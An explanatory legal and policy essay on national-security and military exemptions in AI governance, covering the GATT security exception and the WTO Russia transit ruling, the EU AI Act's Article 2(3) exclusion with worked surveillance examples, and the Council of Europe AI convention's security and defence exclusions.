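# National-security exemptions for military and intelligence AI in international agreements

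## What a national-security exemption does to an agreement

States that agree on rules for a technology usually keep some of their military and intelligence work outside those rules. A national-security exemption is any provision that frees military, defence or intelligence activity from some or all of an agreement's duties. Trade negotiators wrote one into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) as early as 1947. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons keep their weapons programmes away from international inspectors. The European Union included an exemption in the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence (AI). Negotiators of any international agreement on AI would have to decide whether to include one too.

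A data centre can train a commercial model one day and run an intelligence agency's workload the next, using the same chips and looking the same from outside. An agreement that exempts military and intelligence work therefore needs someone to decide what the exemption covers.

### Where the military boundary runs

AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, and often the same system can serve both. This is most true of frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Developers build these models with compute, a term for both the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the amount of calculation those chips do. The unit for that calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step.

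Chips are physical objects that can be counted, but it is much harder to see what they are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes computation as universal and fungible, meaning that any suitable chip can carry out a given calculation and an outsider cannot tell which chip did without further information. A satellite image gives the rough size of a data centre, and other sources may indicate what hardware is inside, but neither shows what the owner uses it for.

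The line between civilian and non-civilian AI is also hard to define on paper. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international regime for civilian AI alone, with separate governance for the rest. It defines civilian AI as everything except AI built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work, but it also bases the distinction on the context in which people apply the technology. These two tests can give different results. If a company trains a model for sale and an intelligence agency then licenses it, the model is civilian based on who built it but not based on who is using it.

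The paper started with the civilian side for practical reasons. Companies did most frontier development, serious risks seemed likely to appear in the civilian sector first, and military arms control would be slow. Civilian rules could also test methods that states might later apply to their armed forces. These are fair reasons to begin with an exemption, but they weaken as militaries and intelligence agencies adopt the same models. The later Oxford report, by the same two lead authors, assumes that this will happen and that future treaties might have to cover even very sensitive uses.

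How much this matters depends on verification, the process by which parties check each other's compliance with an agreement. Harack and colleagues write that verification serves to detect violations, to deter them by making detection likely, and to let compliant states show that they are compliant. But access that shows compliance can also reveal secrets that make the inspected state less secure, a problem called the transparency-security tradeoff. Inspectors who examine nuclear weapons at a base may also learn where the base is vulnerable. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors because of concern that they would expose his security apparatus and that foreign powers would use the knowledge against his regime. The tradeoff is worst where the information is sensitive, where the inspection reveals much that is unrelated to compliance, and where rival intelligence services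 do not already know all of it. A check that revealed only whether a state was compliant might involve no tradeoff.

An exemption settles the tradeoff for one class of activity by giving up transparency, but it also makes it harder to verify compliance at sites that aren't exempt. Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every large data centre, and satellite images reveal an undeclared one. Without an exemption, the undeclared site is itself a violation. If the agreement exempts military sites from declaration, the owner can claim that the site is military, and the other parties cannot check the claim without the access that the exemption denies them. Showing that something does not exist is already the hard part of verification, as Harack and colleagues point out, and an exemption gives states a lawful reason not to try to show it.

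### The forms an exemption can take

Drafters have several ways to write an exemption, and one technique that can take its place:

- A scope exclusion puts an activity wholly outside the agreement, so that no duty applies to it. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes.
- A conditional exception keeps the activity inside the agreement and lets a state depart from a duty only if it meets stated conditions. The security exception in world trade law has this form.
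- A list of eligible sites reverses the default: a site is exempt unless the state offers it. The United States draws up the list of facilities from which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's nuclear inspectorate, may choose.
- Temporary withdrawal takes material out of monitoring for a particular use. A state without nuclear weapons may arrange with the IAEA to suspend monitoring of nuclear material while that material fuels a submarine.
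- Managed access is the alternative to exemption. Inspectors enter the sensitive site under agreed limits, as when a host state under the Chemical Weapons Convention shrouds equipment that has no bearing on chemical weapons.

The form of an exemption affects what other parties learn, even when the activity covered is the same. A state that relies on a scope exclusion need not tell anybody, because the agreement's duties, including any duty to report, don't apply to the excluded activity. A state that relies on a conditional exception must at least invoke it when another party complains, and so admit that it has departed from the rule. Temporary withdrawal can leave a record. Inspectors may not see the material in use, but they can know how much was withdrawn and ask for it to be returned to monitoring. A list of eligible sites shows what the state was willing to offer but may reveal little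 about its other sites.

### Who decides: the security exception in trade law

An exemption is self-judging when only the state invoking it decides whether it applies. With other exemptions, a court, panel or other body can review that decision. The difference can depend on a few words, as the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT shows.

Paragraph (a) of Article XXI lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action relates to fissionable materials (those that can fuel a reactor or a bomb), relates to the arms traffic and the supply of military establishments, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

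Ukraine tested the paragraph in September 2016, when it complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which now administers the GATT, about Russia's transit restrictions. Russia had barred Ukrainian road and rail cargo bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic from crossing the Ukraine-Russia border directly, forcing it to go through Belarus, and had banned the transit of some goods almost entirely. Russia invoked Article XXI(b) and argued that this alone put its actions beyond the reach of a WTO panel. It offered no defence under the trade rules themselves. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed that the clause was self-judging and that a panel could therefore make no findings on it.

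The panel rejected both arguments in the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). It asked whether the words "which it considers" let a state judge only the necessity of its action, or also define its security interests, or even decide whether one of the three headings applies. The panel accepted that the grammar allowed the widest reading. But the three headings exist to limit the state's discretion, and they would limit nothing if the state also judged whether it had met them. Whether there is a war and when a government acted are also matters of fact. The panel added that the widest reading would make a state's trade obligations depend on its own will.

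The panel also went back to the drafting record. In July 1947 the American delegate, whose government had proposed the clause, told the other negotiators that an exception for anything "relating to a Member's security interests" would "permit anything under the sun". He was thinking of 1939 to 1941, when the United States controlled its trade because of the war but had not yet joined it. When Australia asked whether the disputes procedure would still apply, he said that it would. But he also said that nobody could accuse a state acting under the exception of a violation, only seek redress for the harm, so his answer was less clear-cut than the panel's use of it suggests.

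What came out was a split test:

- The panel itself decides whether one of the three headings applies. An "emergency in international relations" means armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or general instability in or around a state. A political or economic quarrel is not enough.
- The state defines its own essential security interests, but in good faith, and it has to spell them out. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more detail it owes.
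- The panel checks that the action is not *implausible* as a way to protect those interests.
- The state alone decides whether the action is necessary.

Russia met the panel's test for using the security exception. It had described the emergency only through a "hypothetical" about unrest, refugees and lost border control in a neighbouring country, because its representative said there was information Russia could not disclose. The panel found this minimally satisfactory, given that the UN General Assembly had already recognised an armed conflict. Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel agreed that they were a direct response to that agreement, but called this a partial explanation and held that the agreement and the emergency were connected. The panel considered that Ukraine would, in normal times, have made out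 a case that the restrictions broke the rules on freedom of transit. The exception therefore decided the outcome, which came just over two and a half years after Ukraine first complained.

*Separating the political from the economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) argues that the ruling denies states a unilateral say over the exception and opens a way for later panels to review abuses. That is right in principle, but the review is limited. A government with a real conflict on its border has to say very little, and no one reviews whether it needed to act.

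Even this much review is more than the United States accepts. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asked WTO members to adopt an interpretation under which each state would judge for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. A panel would only record that the state had invoked the exception. The paper mainly argues that litigation over security is futile, since no government will withdraw a measure it thinks essential because a trade panel disapproves. This argument has some force, and it would have at least as much if applied to an order to open an intelligence agency's data centre. But even if a ruling could not make a state comply, a finding that its excuse was false would still help other parties decide whether to stay in an agreement. The ministerial conference that followed in Yaoundé,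 Cameroon, failed to deliver meaningful reform, according to Lokmat Times' *WTO reform stalls, US pushes own trade path* (2026).

Two features of Article XXI would work badly in an AI agreement. The panel could review Russia's claim because the relevant facts, such as General Assembly resolutions, sanctions and the dates of decrees, were public. A claim that a particular cluster of chips is doing intelligence work could not be checked against public facts of this kind. Also, paragraph (a), which lets a state withhold information, has none of the three headings that limit paragraph (b). Russia cited paragraph (a) as a reason not to explain itself further, Ukraine objected that it could not excuse a state from proving its case, and the panel decided the dispute on what Russia had already offered. A right to withhold information is a side issue in a trade treaty, but verification consists largely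 of providing information, so the same provision in an AI agreement could cancel most of the duties that matter.

### Three questions for each case

The exemptions in the following cases differ in wording, age and subject, but three questions apply to all of them: what the exemption excludes from the agreement, who decides whether an activity qualifies, and what outsiders can still check.

Article XXI(b) lets a state set aside any GATT duty, but only under the article's three headings. A panel judges whether a heading applies, while the state judges whether its action is necessary. Outsiders can check the public circumstances but cannot demand the state's reasons in full.

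A narrow exemption can end up covering a wide range of activities if the state using it has sole authority to decide which ones qualify. A broad exemption may do less damage if other parties can measure how much a state has exempted. For AI, much would depend on whether those parties know if a state has exempted ten thousand chips or a million.

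## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military, defence and national-security systems

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it directly binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that identify people by their faces, and puts separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Most duties fall either on the provider, who develops a system and supplies it under its own name, or on the deployer, who uses it. A public authority can be either. Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national-security systems from the Act entirely.

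### What Article 2(3) covers

The third paragraph of Article 2 contains three provisions that do different jobs:

- Under the competence clause, the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law" and does not affect the member states' powers over national security, whichever body a state entrusts with the work.
- Under the purpose clause, the Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as somebody places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It does not matter who does this, or whether they have modified the system.
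- The output clause deals with systems that stay abroad. The Act normally applies to a foreign company if somebody in the Union uses the results its software produces. The output clause lifts that rule where the only use in the Union is for military, defence or national-security purposes. A firm outside Europe could analyse satellite images on its own servers and send the results to a European defence ministry, and the Act would not apply.

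The exclusion's scope depends mostly on its purpose clause. "Placing on the market" means the first commercial supply of a system in the Union. "Putting into service" means supply for first use, including an organisation's own use of a system it built. Each of these events, and each later use, must qualify for the exclusion separately.

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explains that the exclusion depends on the purpose or use of the system, not the type of organisation. The Act does not cover a private contractor that runs live face recognition for an intelligence agency, but it does cover that contractor when it does the same job for a police force. A company that offers one product to both customers must make the product comply, because it is not supplying it exclusively for an excluded purpose.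 The intelligence agency still has no duties under the Act when it uses that product for national security, and neither does an army that buys ordinary office software for military work. The word "exclusively" therefore restricts suppliers much more than it restricts armies and agencies.

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a plain-language summary, describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national-security purposes. This shorthand is misleading because the Act's exclusion clause depends on supply and use and does not mention design.

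### The two justifications

Recital 24, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of the Act that explain its rules and guide their interpretation, justifies the exclusion separately for military and defence purposes and for national security. Both justifications cite Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states. For military and defence purposes, the recital adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. For national security, it also cites the "specific nature and operational needs" of the work and the national rules that already apply to it.

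The argument from Article 4(2) concerns the division of powers inside the EU. It would not apply to an international AI agreement, because the governments negotiating one would have full power to bind their own armed forces and agencies. The need for operational secrecy would still apply. The argument that other law already covers the field would also apply, but only to the extent that such law exists. International law regulates how armies use weapons, but it has far fewer rules on how an intelligence agency should train or test a model.

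The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads Article 4(2) more narrowly than many governments would like. In *Privacy International* (2020), it accepted that member states define their own essential security interests, but held that a national measure is not exempt from EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security. This may explain why governments wanted more than the competence clause, since a general statement that the Act does not affect national powers would have let the Court decide where those powers end.

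### How national security entered the clause

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group that campaigned against a wide exemption, quotes this wording and proposes an amendment to it in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022).

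The Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate, introduced the national-security exclusion. Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021, and its partial compromise text clarified that national security lay outside the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU ministers to take stock of EU Council Presidency's work*.

France then defended the exclusion most insistently. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) analyses more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022 the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position. The Council's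 common position excluded national security, defence and military purposes together, as eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* records.

The wording was still changing in December 2023, during the final talks between the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission. In *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning published a text that the Council proposed during those talks. Its purpose clause covered systems "exclusively for military or defence purposes", and only its competence clause mentioned national security. If that text had become law, an intelligence agency would have had to rely on the competence clause and on the Court's view of its limits. The adopted Act mentions national security in all three provisions, so the negotiators must have restored it afterwards. They also narrowed the output clause slightly by adding the word "exclusively". A source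 in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that "this battle was one of the toughest and we lost it".

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, writes that member states tried to put an almost identical clause into a proposed privacy regulation in 2021, after the EU Court of Justice ruled against them on national security in 2020. She sees the AI Act's clause as the latest step in a long dispute between the member states and the Court.

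Police forces lobbied as well. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* describes how the European Clearing Board, an informal group that senior police officers set up, won changes to the Council's position on biometrics and law enforcement. But the police obtained exceptions only to particular rules, whereas the Act excludes national-security systems completely, so the rules that apply to an operation depend heavily on whether it counts as policing or national security.

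### One surveillance system, three users

Suppose a member state's army hires a company to build a camera network that will guard its bases. The network compares passing faces with a watch list in real time.

The EU AI Act applies to neither the company nor the army while a company supplies an AI system only to an army, exclusively for military purposes, and the army uses it only for those purposes. The company does not have to compile the Act's technical documentation or show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

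The army then lends the network to a city's police for a week to look for pickpockets at a festival. Under Recital 24, a system used outside its excluded purpose, "temporarily or permanently", comes within the Act, and whoever uses it for the new purpose has to ensure that it complies. The European Commission expects the police, as the new users, to check compliance before they start.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned real-time face recognition in public places for law enforcement, except to find particular victims, prevent threats such as terrorist attacks, or find suspects in certain serious crimes. Police could not use it to find a pickpocket, for example, because pickpocketing is not serious enough. Even to find a murder suspect, they would need a national law that allows such use, an assessment of its impact on fundamental rights, and authorisation from a judge or an independent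 authority. No member state had passed such a law as of February 2025, according to *EU's AI Act* (Shrishak, 2025), so police could not yet use any of the exceptions.

If the police searched recorded footage instead, the ban on real-time use would not apply, but the high-risk requirements would apply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these requirements from August 2026 for systems of this kind.

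It is also unclear who would have to meet those requirements, since many of them concern how the provider built the system. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This suggests the duties would fall on the police, or perhaps on the army as the lender. Neither built the network, and the army may have classified the training data.

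Finally, the company sells the network to shopping centres. The company is now an ordinary provider and must meet all the high-risk duties once they apply. The shopping centres are deployers and have their own duties. The ban on live face recognition does not cover the shopping centres unless they act for law enforcement, but data-protection law still applies. The army's continued use of its own copy remains outside the Act.

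When the Act applies depends on the order of the sales. A company that offers the network to the army and the police at the same time is a dual-use provider from the start and has to comply from its first sale. If it sells to the army first, it can design, train and field the same network without any check under the Act, and has to comply only when it looks for civilian customers. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi says this is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data and trained the model.

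Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputed the idea that military AI has no governance, since defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. This correction is fair, but armies write those standards for their own needs, which differ from those of civilians in places such as shopping centres. It may also be hard to notice when a system changes hands. The European Defence Fund is the EU's programme for defence research, and Besliu reports that no EU institution has authority to track AI systems from its projects once they end.

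### General-purpose models

The Act regulates AI models separately from the systems built with them. A chatbot is a system, and the model inside it may also power a coding tool or an intelligence agency's search engine. Since August 2025, a provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has had duties for the model itself, such as documenting it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

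The purpose clause and the output clause exempt only "AI systems". The omission of models looks deliberate, because two other exclusions in the same article, for scientific research and for development before a product reaches the market, cover "AI systems or AI models". On this wording, a company that sells a large model both to the public and to a defence ministry still has all the Act's duties for models, because the civilian sale places the model on the market and the sale to the ministry doesn't change that. Only the ministry's own system and its military use of that system fall outside the Act.

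It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company trains only for a defence ministry. Read literally, it does, because the purpose clause does not mention models and selling to a ministry is a commercial supply. The company could reply that the competence clause is not limited to systems. It would also be odd for the Act to exempt a targeting system from every duty while requiring the developer of the model inside it to report incidents to the EU.

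The company might not avoid the problem by delivering a finished system and no separate model, because the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and supplies that system or puts it into service. An exception for some purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. This leaves open what happens when the system containing the model is itself exempt under Article 2(3). The competence argument seems strongest for a model an intelligence agency trains for itself and weakest for one a private company trains and sells.

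Most developers of the largest models sell to the public as well as to the military, so for now this easy case matters more. A military sale does not remove their duties for a model, because those duties apply before any customer has chosen a use for it. The duties may still be less effective in military use. A provider can evaluate its model before release, but it may never hear about an incident inside a classified system.

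### National security at the Court of Justice

The Court's main rulings on national security concern data retention. Several governments had required telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications, and argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the purpose was national security. The Court rejected this argument in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). It held that the national-security exception covers what the state does by itself. When a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies and the Court can review the measure.

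The judgment also defined national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including from activities such as terrorism that could seriously destabilise the country. In other cases the Court has held that road safety and the organisation of the courts do not qualify.

Article 2(3) seems to conflict with this, because its exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" and so covers private companies too. Vogiatzoglou argues that the clause disregards the Court's distinction between state and private activity, and that the Court's case law would override the Act. She presents this as arguable, and it is open to doubt. In the data-retention cases, governments were trying to escape privacy laws that applied to the companies concerned, whereas in the AI Act the EU's own legislature chose not to regulate. It therefore isn't obvious that a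 company can breach the Act through activity that the Act's text excludes.

The rulings more strongly support the view that other EU law still applies. If an intelligence agency's system uses personal data that private companies or the police first collected, EU data-protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights cover that processing even if the AI Act excludes the system. On Vogiatzoglou's reading, only systems that use no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU, fall entirely outside data-protection law.

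### The critics and the governments' reply

Civil-society groups worry most about what counts as national security. *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'*, an opinion piece in EUobserver, objects that the term has no agreed definition and is therefore open to abuse. The Court has defined it, but EU law defines public security, which is a matter for ordinary policing, in very similar terms. The Court considers a threat to national security more serious and more specific than the general risk of disturbances or serious crime.

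That line is hard to apply. The Court gives terrorism as an example of a threat to national security, and the Act lists it as one of the grounds for police use of live face recognition. Police who use it to follow a terrorist suspect under the law-enforcement rules need authorisation and an impact assessment, but the Act requires neither if the government calls the same operation national security. Providers have an even harder task because they must classify their products at the time of sale, before anyone knows what threat the buyer will face.

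Maggiore and fellow journalists write that police with national-security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance against climate protests. Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, protecting the public against threats to public security is part of police work, and AI systems used for it fall within the Act. So do the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. But the guidelines are not binding, and Shrishak points out that they add nothing to existing case law on whether police could use the exemption to get around the bans. The journalists' claim probably overstates what the law allows, though a government might still try to use the exemption this way.

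The governments rely mainly on the arguments in Recital 24, that the treaty leaves national security to them, that the work has special operational needs, and that national rules already govern it. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer who is critical of state use of algorithms, offered Maggiore and colleagues a related reassurance, that an exception from the AI Act does not make a practice lawful, because national constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replied that such protection usually comes after the harm, and that the people affected often cannot complain. The governments' case is convincing for their own agencies' secret operations, but much less so for companies that develop and sell products in the ordinary market, which the EU clearly has the power to regulate.

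Vogiatzoglou expects the market to limit the harm from the exclusion. Agencies often lack the money and skills to build their own systems, and a supplier that also wants to sell to the police must either comply with the Act or maintain a second version. Developing a product for national security alone may not be profitable. This is plausible for small suppliers, but a large defence budget could make such a product profitable.

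### Enforcement and guidance up to late 2026

The Court of Justice could reject a government's claim that a use of AI was for national security, because Article 2(3) has no self-judging phrase like the GATT's "which it considers necessary". But someone would first have to discover the use and bring a case, and no ruling on the clause had emerged by October 2026.

Hungary came close to testing the exemption in 2025, when it criminalised participation in Pride events and enabled real-time face recognition against protesters. ECNL and two other groups urged the Commission to start proceedings against Hungary for breaching the Act. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reports that Hungary had not invoked the national-security exemption, but warns that a government could easily use it to justify such practices. Hungary has had little need to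 invoke it. A year after the Act's bans took effect, no regulator had announced any action to enforce them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of Article 2 in 2026 but did not change the wording of the military and national-security exclusion. The Commission has not issued guidelines devoted to the exclusion either. The list in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which runs to July 2026, includes none.

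The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems suggest how regulators might test a supplier's claim that its product is exclusively for national security. The guidelines determine a system's purpose from the provider's instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents together. A provider that rules out high-risk uses in its terms of service but promotes them elsewhere is still subject to the high-risk rules. If regulators applied the same approach to Article 2(3), a "national security only" label would not exempt a product whose brochure showed city police using it. The approach would be of little use against a company that sold only to an intelligence agency and did not advertise.

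## The Council of Europe convention's exclusions for national security and defence

Five weeks after the AI Act entered into force, the EU signed a treaty with similar exclusions for national security and defence. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law comes from the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The organisation's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which a court in Strasbourg enforces. The AI convention requires its parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement.

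The Council of Europe convention is much looser than the AI Act. Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable discretion over how to carry them out. The convention places duties on states, not directly on companies. A party must apply it to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other firms, the party must address the risks but may choose how, and it must declare its choice. Article 3 excludes three kinds of activity from the convention, each in different words.

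### Security, research and defence

The first exclusion, for national security, is in Article 3.2 of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the text negotiators completed in March 2024, two months before ministers adopted it. A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but may still apply it to its security services. The exclusion is made "with the understanding that" these activities are consistent with applicable international law, including human-rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions and processes.

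Article 3.3 excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The provisions on controlled environments for testing and on the exchange of risk information between parties, including risks that arise in research, still apply. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), if developers later release a system, its design and development should in principle comply too. The research exclusion therefore mostly postpones duties. Articles 3.2 and 3.4 contain no similar limits and do not preserve even the exchange of information.

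Article 3.4 excludes defence in a single sentence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It sets no expectation about conduct and gives parties no way to opt in, so a government that wanted to hold its army to the same principles would have to do so outside the convention. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, its founding treaty, which puts defence beyond the organisation's remit. The explanatory report adds only that international law still covers AI in defence.

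The Council of Europe's Statute explains the convention's defence exclusion, but it did not require the drafters to leave armed forces out so completely. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, written for the International Commission of Jurists, a human-rights organisation, Babická and Giacomin accept that weapons, alliances and military operations are outside the Council's competence. But the same Statute gives the Council competence over human rights, and the European Convention on Human Rights does apply to defence, which is why it has a procedure for states to suspend some rights in wartime.

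Some activities could fall under either Article 3.2, which covers national security, or Article 3.4, which covers national defence. One example is a military intelligence service using AI to sort intercepted messages. If its government relies on Article 3.2, it accepts the expectation that the work will comply with international human-rights law, whereas Article 3.4 has no such condition. Other treaties bind the service in either case, so the practical difference may be small.

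### When a system serves both security and policing

The explanatory report is the best guide to what Article 3.2 covers, although its opening states that it is not an authoritative interpretation. Stoyanova treats the report as a supplementary aid to interpretation because the states negotiated it together with the treaty.

According to the report, the state may use the exclusion whichever body does the work. If an intelligence service hires a contractor to run its surveillance software, the state need not apply the convention to the contractor either. Article 2(3) of the AI Act takes the same approach. The convention's exclusion applies "only if and insofar" as the activity relates to national security, so the convention still covers dual-use systems to the extent that their intended uses include other purposes. It also covers ordinary law enforcement, including work against threats to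 public security, as long as national-security interests "are not at stake".

Suppose a security service and a city's police share one face-recognition network. The AI Act covers the supplier's whole product, because the Act's exemption requires that a system be used "exclusively" for purposes such as national security. The convention instead divides the network by activity, so it excludes the security service's searches but covers a police search for a burglar. Work that serves both, such as training the model that matches the faces, is harder to classify. The word "insofar" doesn't explain how to split a single training run, and a government could argue that the training is either inside or outside the convention.

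The phrase about interests at stake creates a second difficulty. A police investigation into a terrorist plot is law enforcement, but it also affects national security, so under the explanatory report it can fall outside the convention. Neither document specifies who decides when that has happened. Article 3.2 is not worded as self-judging, so another party could dispute a government's claim that the exclusion applies. The convention's follow-up chapter provides only for help towards a "friendly settlement" of such a dispute.

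### What changed between December 2023 and March 2024

Three months before they finished, the negotiators still had four versions of the national-security clause in front of them. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December set them out side by side:

- Option A freed a party from applying the convention to AI systems that protect "essential national security interests", including through foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence, *if* the activities were consistent with international law and respected democratic institutions.
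- Option A2 was similar, but did not mention democratic institutions.
- Option B preserved each party's ability to take the measures "that it determines are necessary" for its national security, consistent with its obligations under international law. This was the self-judging version.
- Option C let a party restrict particular provisions if the activities were necessary to protect essential security interests and were consistent with international law. This was a conditional exception.

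The final text follows Option A in structure but is looser in two places. It drops the word "essential", so an activity need only relate to some national-security interest, and it replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". Under Option A, a service that broke human-rights law would arguably have lost the exemption, and its state would also have breached the AI convention. Under the final wording, it is doubtful that such a violation has any consequence under the convention, because "with the understanding that" does not clearly set a condition. No published document explains why the negotiators changed the wording, so this reading is an inference from the change itself. The explanatory report is firmer than the treaty and states that national-security activities "must nevertheless" comply with international law, but the obligations it lists come from other treaties.

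The final text avoids the self-judging language of Option B. It also drops the reference to intelligence work, which probably changes little, because intelligence services would rely on the national security exclusion in any case. The defence clause moved closer to the Statute's wording. In December it covered AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence", and it now covers all "matters" relating to defence, which is at least as wide. The explanatory report has a passage on dual-use systems for national security but no similar passage for defence.

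### Who asked for the exclusions

The public record does not show which governments wanted the exclusions. The December draft does not attribute its options to anyone. When Stoyanova asked the negotiating committee's secretariat for the preparatory documents in 2025, it replied that they were not publicly accessible, "including the positions of different states". In early 2023 the committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, had called disclosing delegations' positions unacceptable, saying that delegates need to be able to speak without being quoted publicly. Apart from the published drafts, Stoyanova found one file with some states' comments on the first draft of 2022, which Statewatch had put online.

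Babická and Giacomin cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to limit the convention to public authorities and firms acting for them. Those reports concern the private sector and are not evidence about the security exclusions. For the security and defence exclusions, they name only the European Commission, which they say lobbied for an explicit exclusion in line with the AI Act.

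The European Commission's later *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which asked EU governments to approve the convention, is consistent with this account but does not prove it. The Commission argued that the EU had the power to conclude the convention because it overlaps with the AI Act. It wrote that the Act's scope covers the convention's, including the exemptions for research, national security and military activities. That argument would have been harder to make if the convention had bound intelligence services, because the EU's own treaty leaves that field to the member states. The Commission therefore had an institutional reason to want the exclusion, but this does not show how hard it pushed or who else agreed. The non-European governments may well have wanted the same thing, and no public evidence settles the question.

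### Limiting a right without leaving security out

Critics of the exclusion start from how existing human-rights treaties deal with security. CINGO, the body that represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, made this argument during the negotiations in its position paper *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*. The European Convention on Human Rights names national security as a legitimate ground for restricting certain rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression, but does not exempt security services from the treaty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, works similarly.

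Suppose a security service uses AI to select people for surveillance, and one of them takes the case to the European Court of Human Rights. The court asks whether national law provided for the measure, whether it served a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. National security counts as a legitimate aim, but the government must still justify the measure on the other points. States have some latitude in that judgement, though Babická and Giacomin concede that the court has not been consistent about how much, particularly in terrorism cases. Under Article 3.2 of the AI convention, by contrast, the convention's duties don't apply to the surveillance, so the government has nothing to justify under that convention.

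CINGO proposed that the drafters either not mention national security and let national courts weigh it under existing treaties, or mention it only as a ground for restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. Option C in the December draft came closest to the second proposal.

The exclusion arguably takes no rights away from anyone, because the European Convention on Human Rights still binds the security services and Article 21 of the AI convention preserves all existing rights. The explanatory report also states that the convention creates no new human rights, and that security activities which interfere with rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate where the relevant treaties require it.

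The reply is correct about rights, but the AI convention consists largely of duties that help people use them. Parties must ensure that AI systems with significant effects on human rights are documented, that affected people get enough information to contest a decision, and that they can complain to an authority. They must also provide for risk assessment, monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. The European Convention on Human Rights has no such list for AI. A person flagged by a secret system may have a good case in Strasbourg and never know it. Stoyanova argues that the AI convention's principles can guide the development of human-rights standards, so the Strasbourg court might in time adopt some of them. In a security case, though, a government could answer that the states deliberately excluded security from the AI convention.

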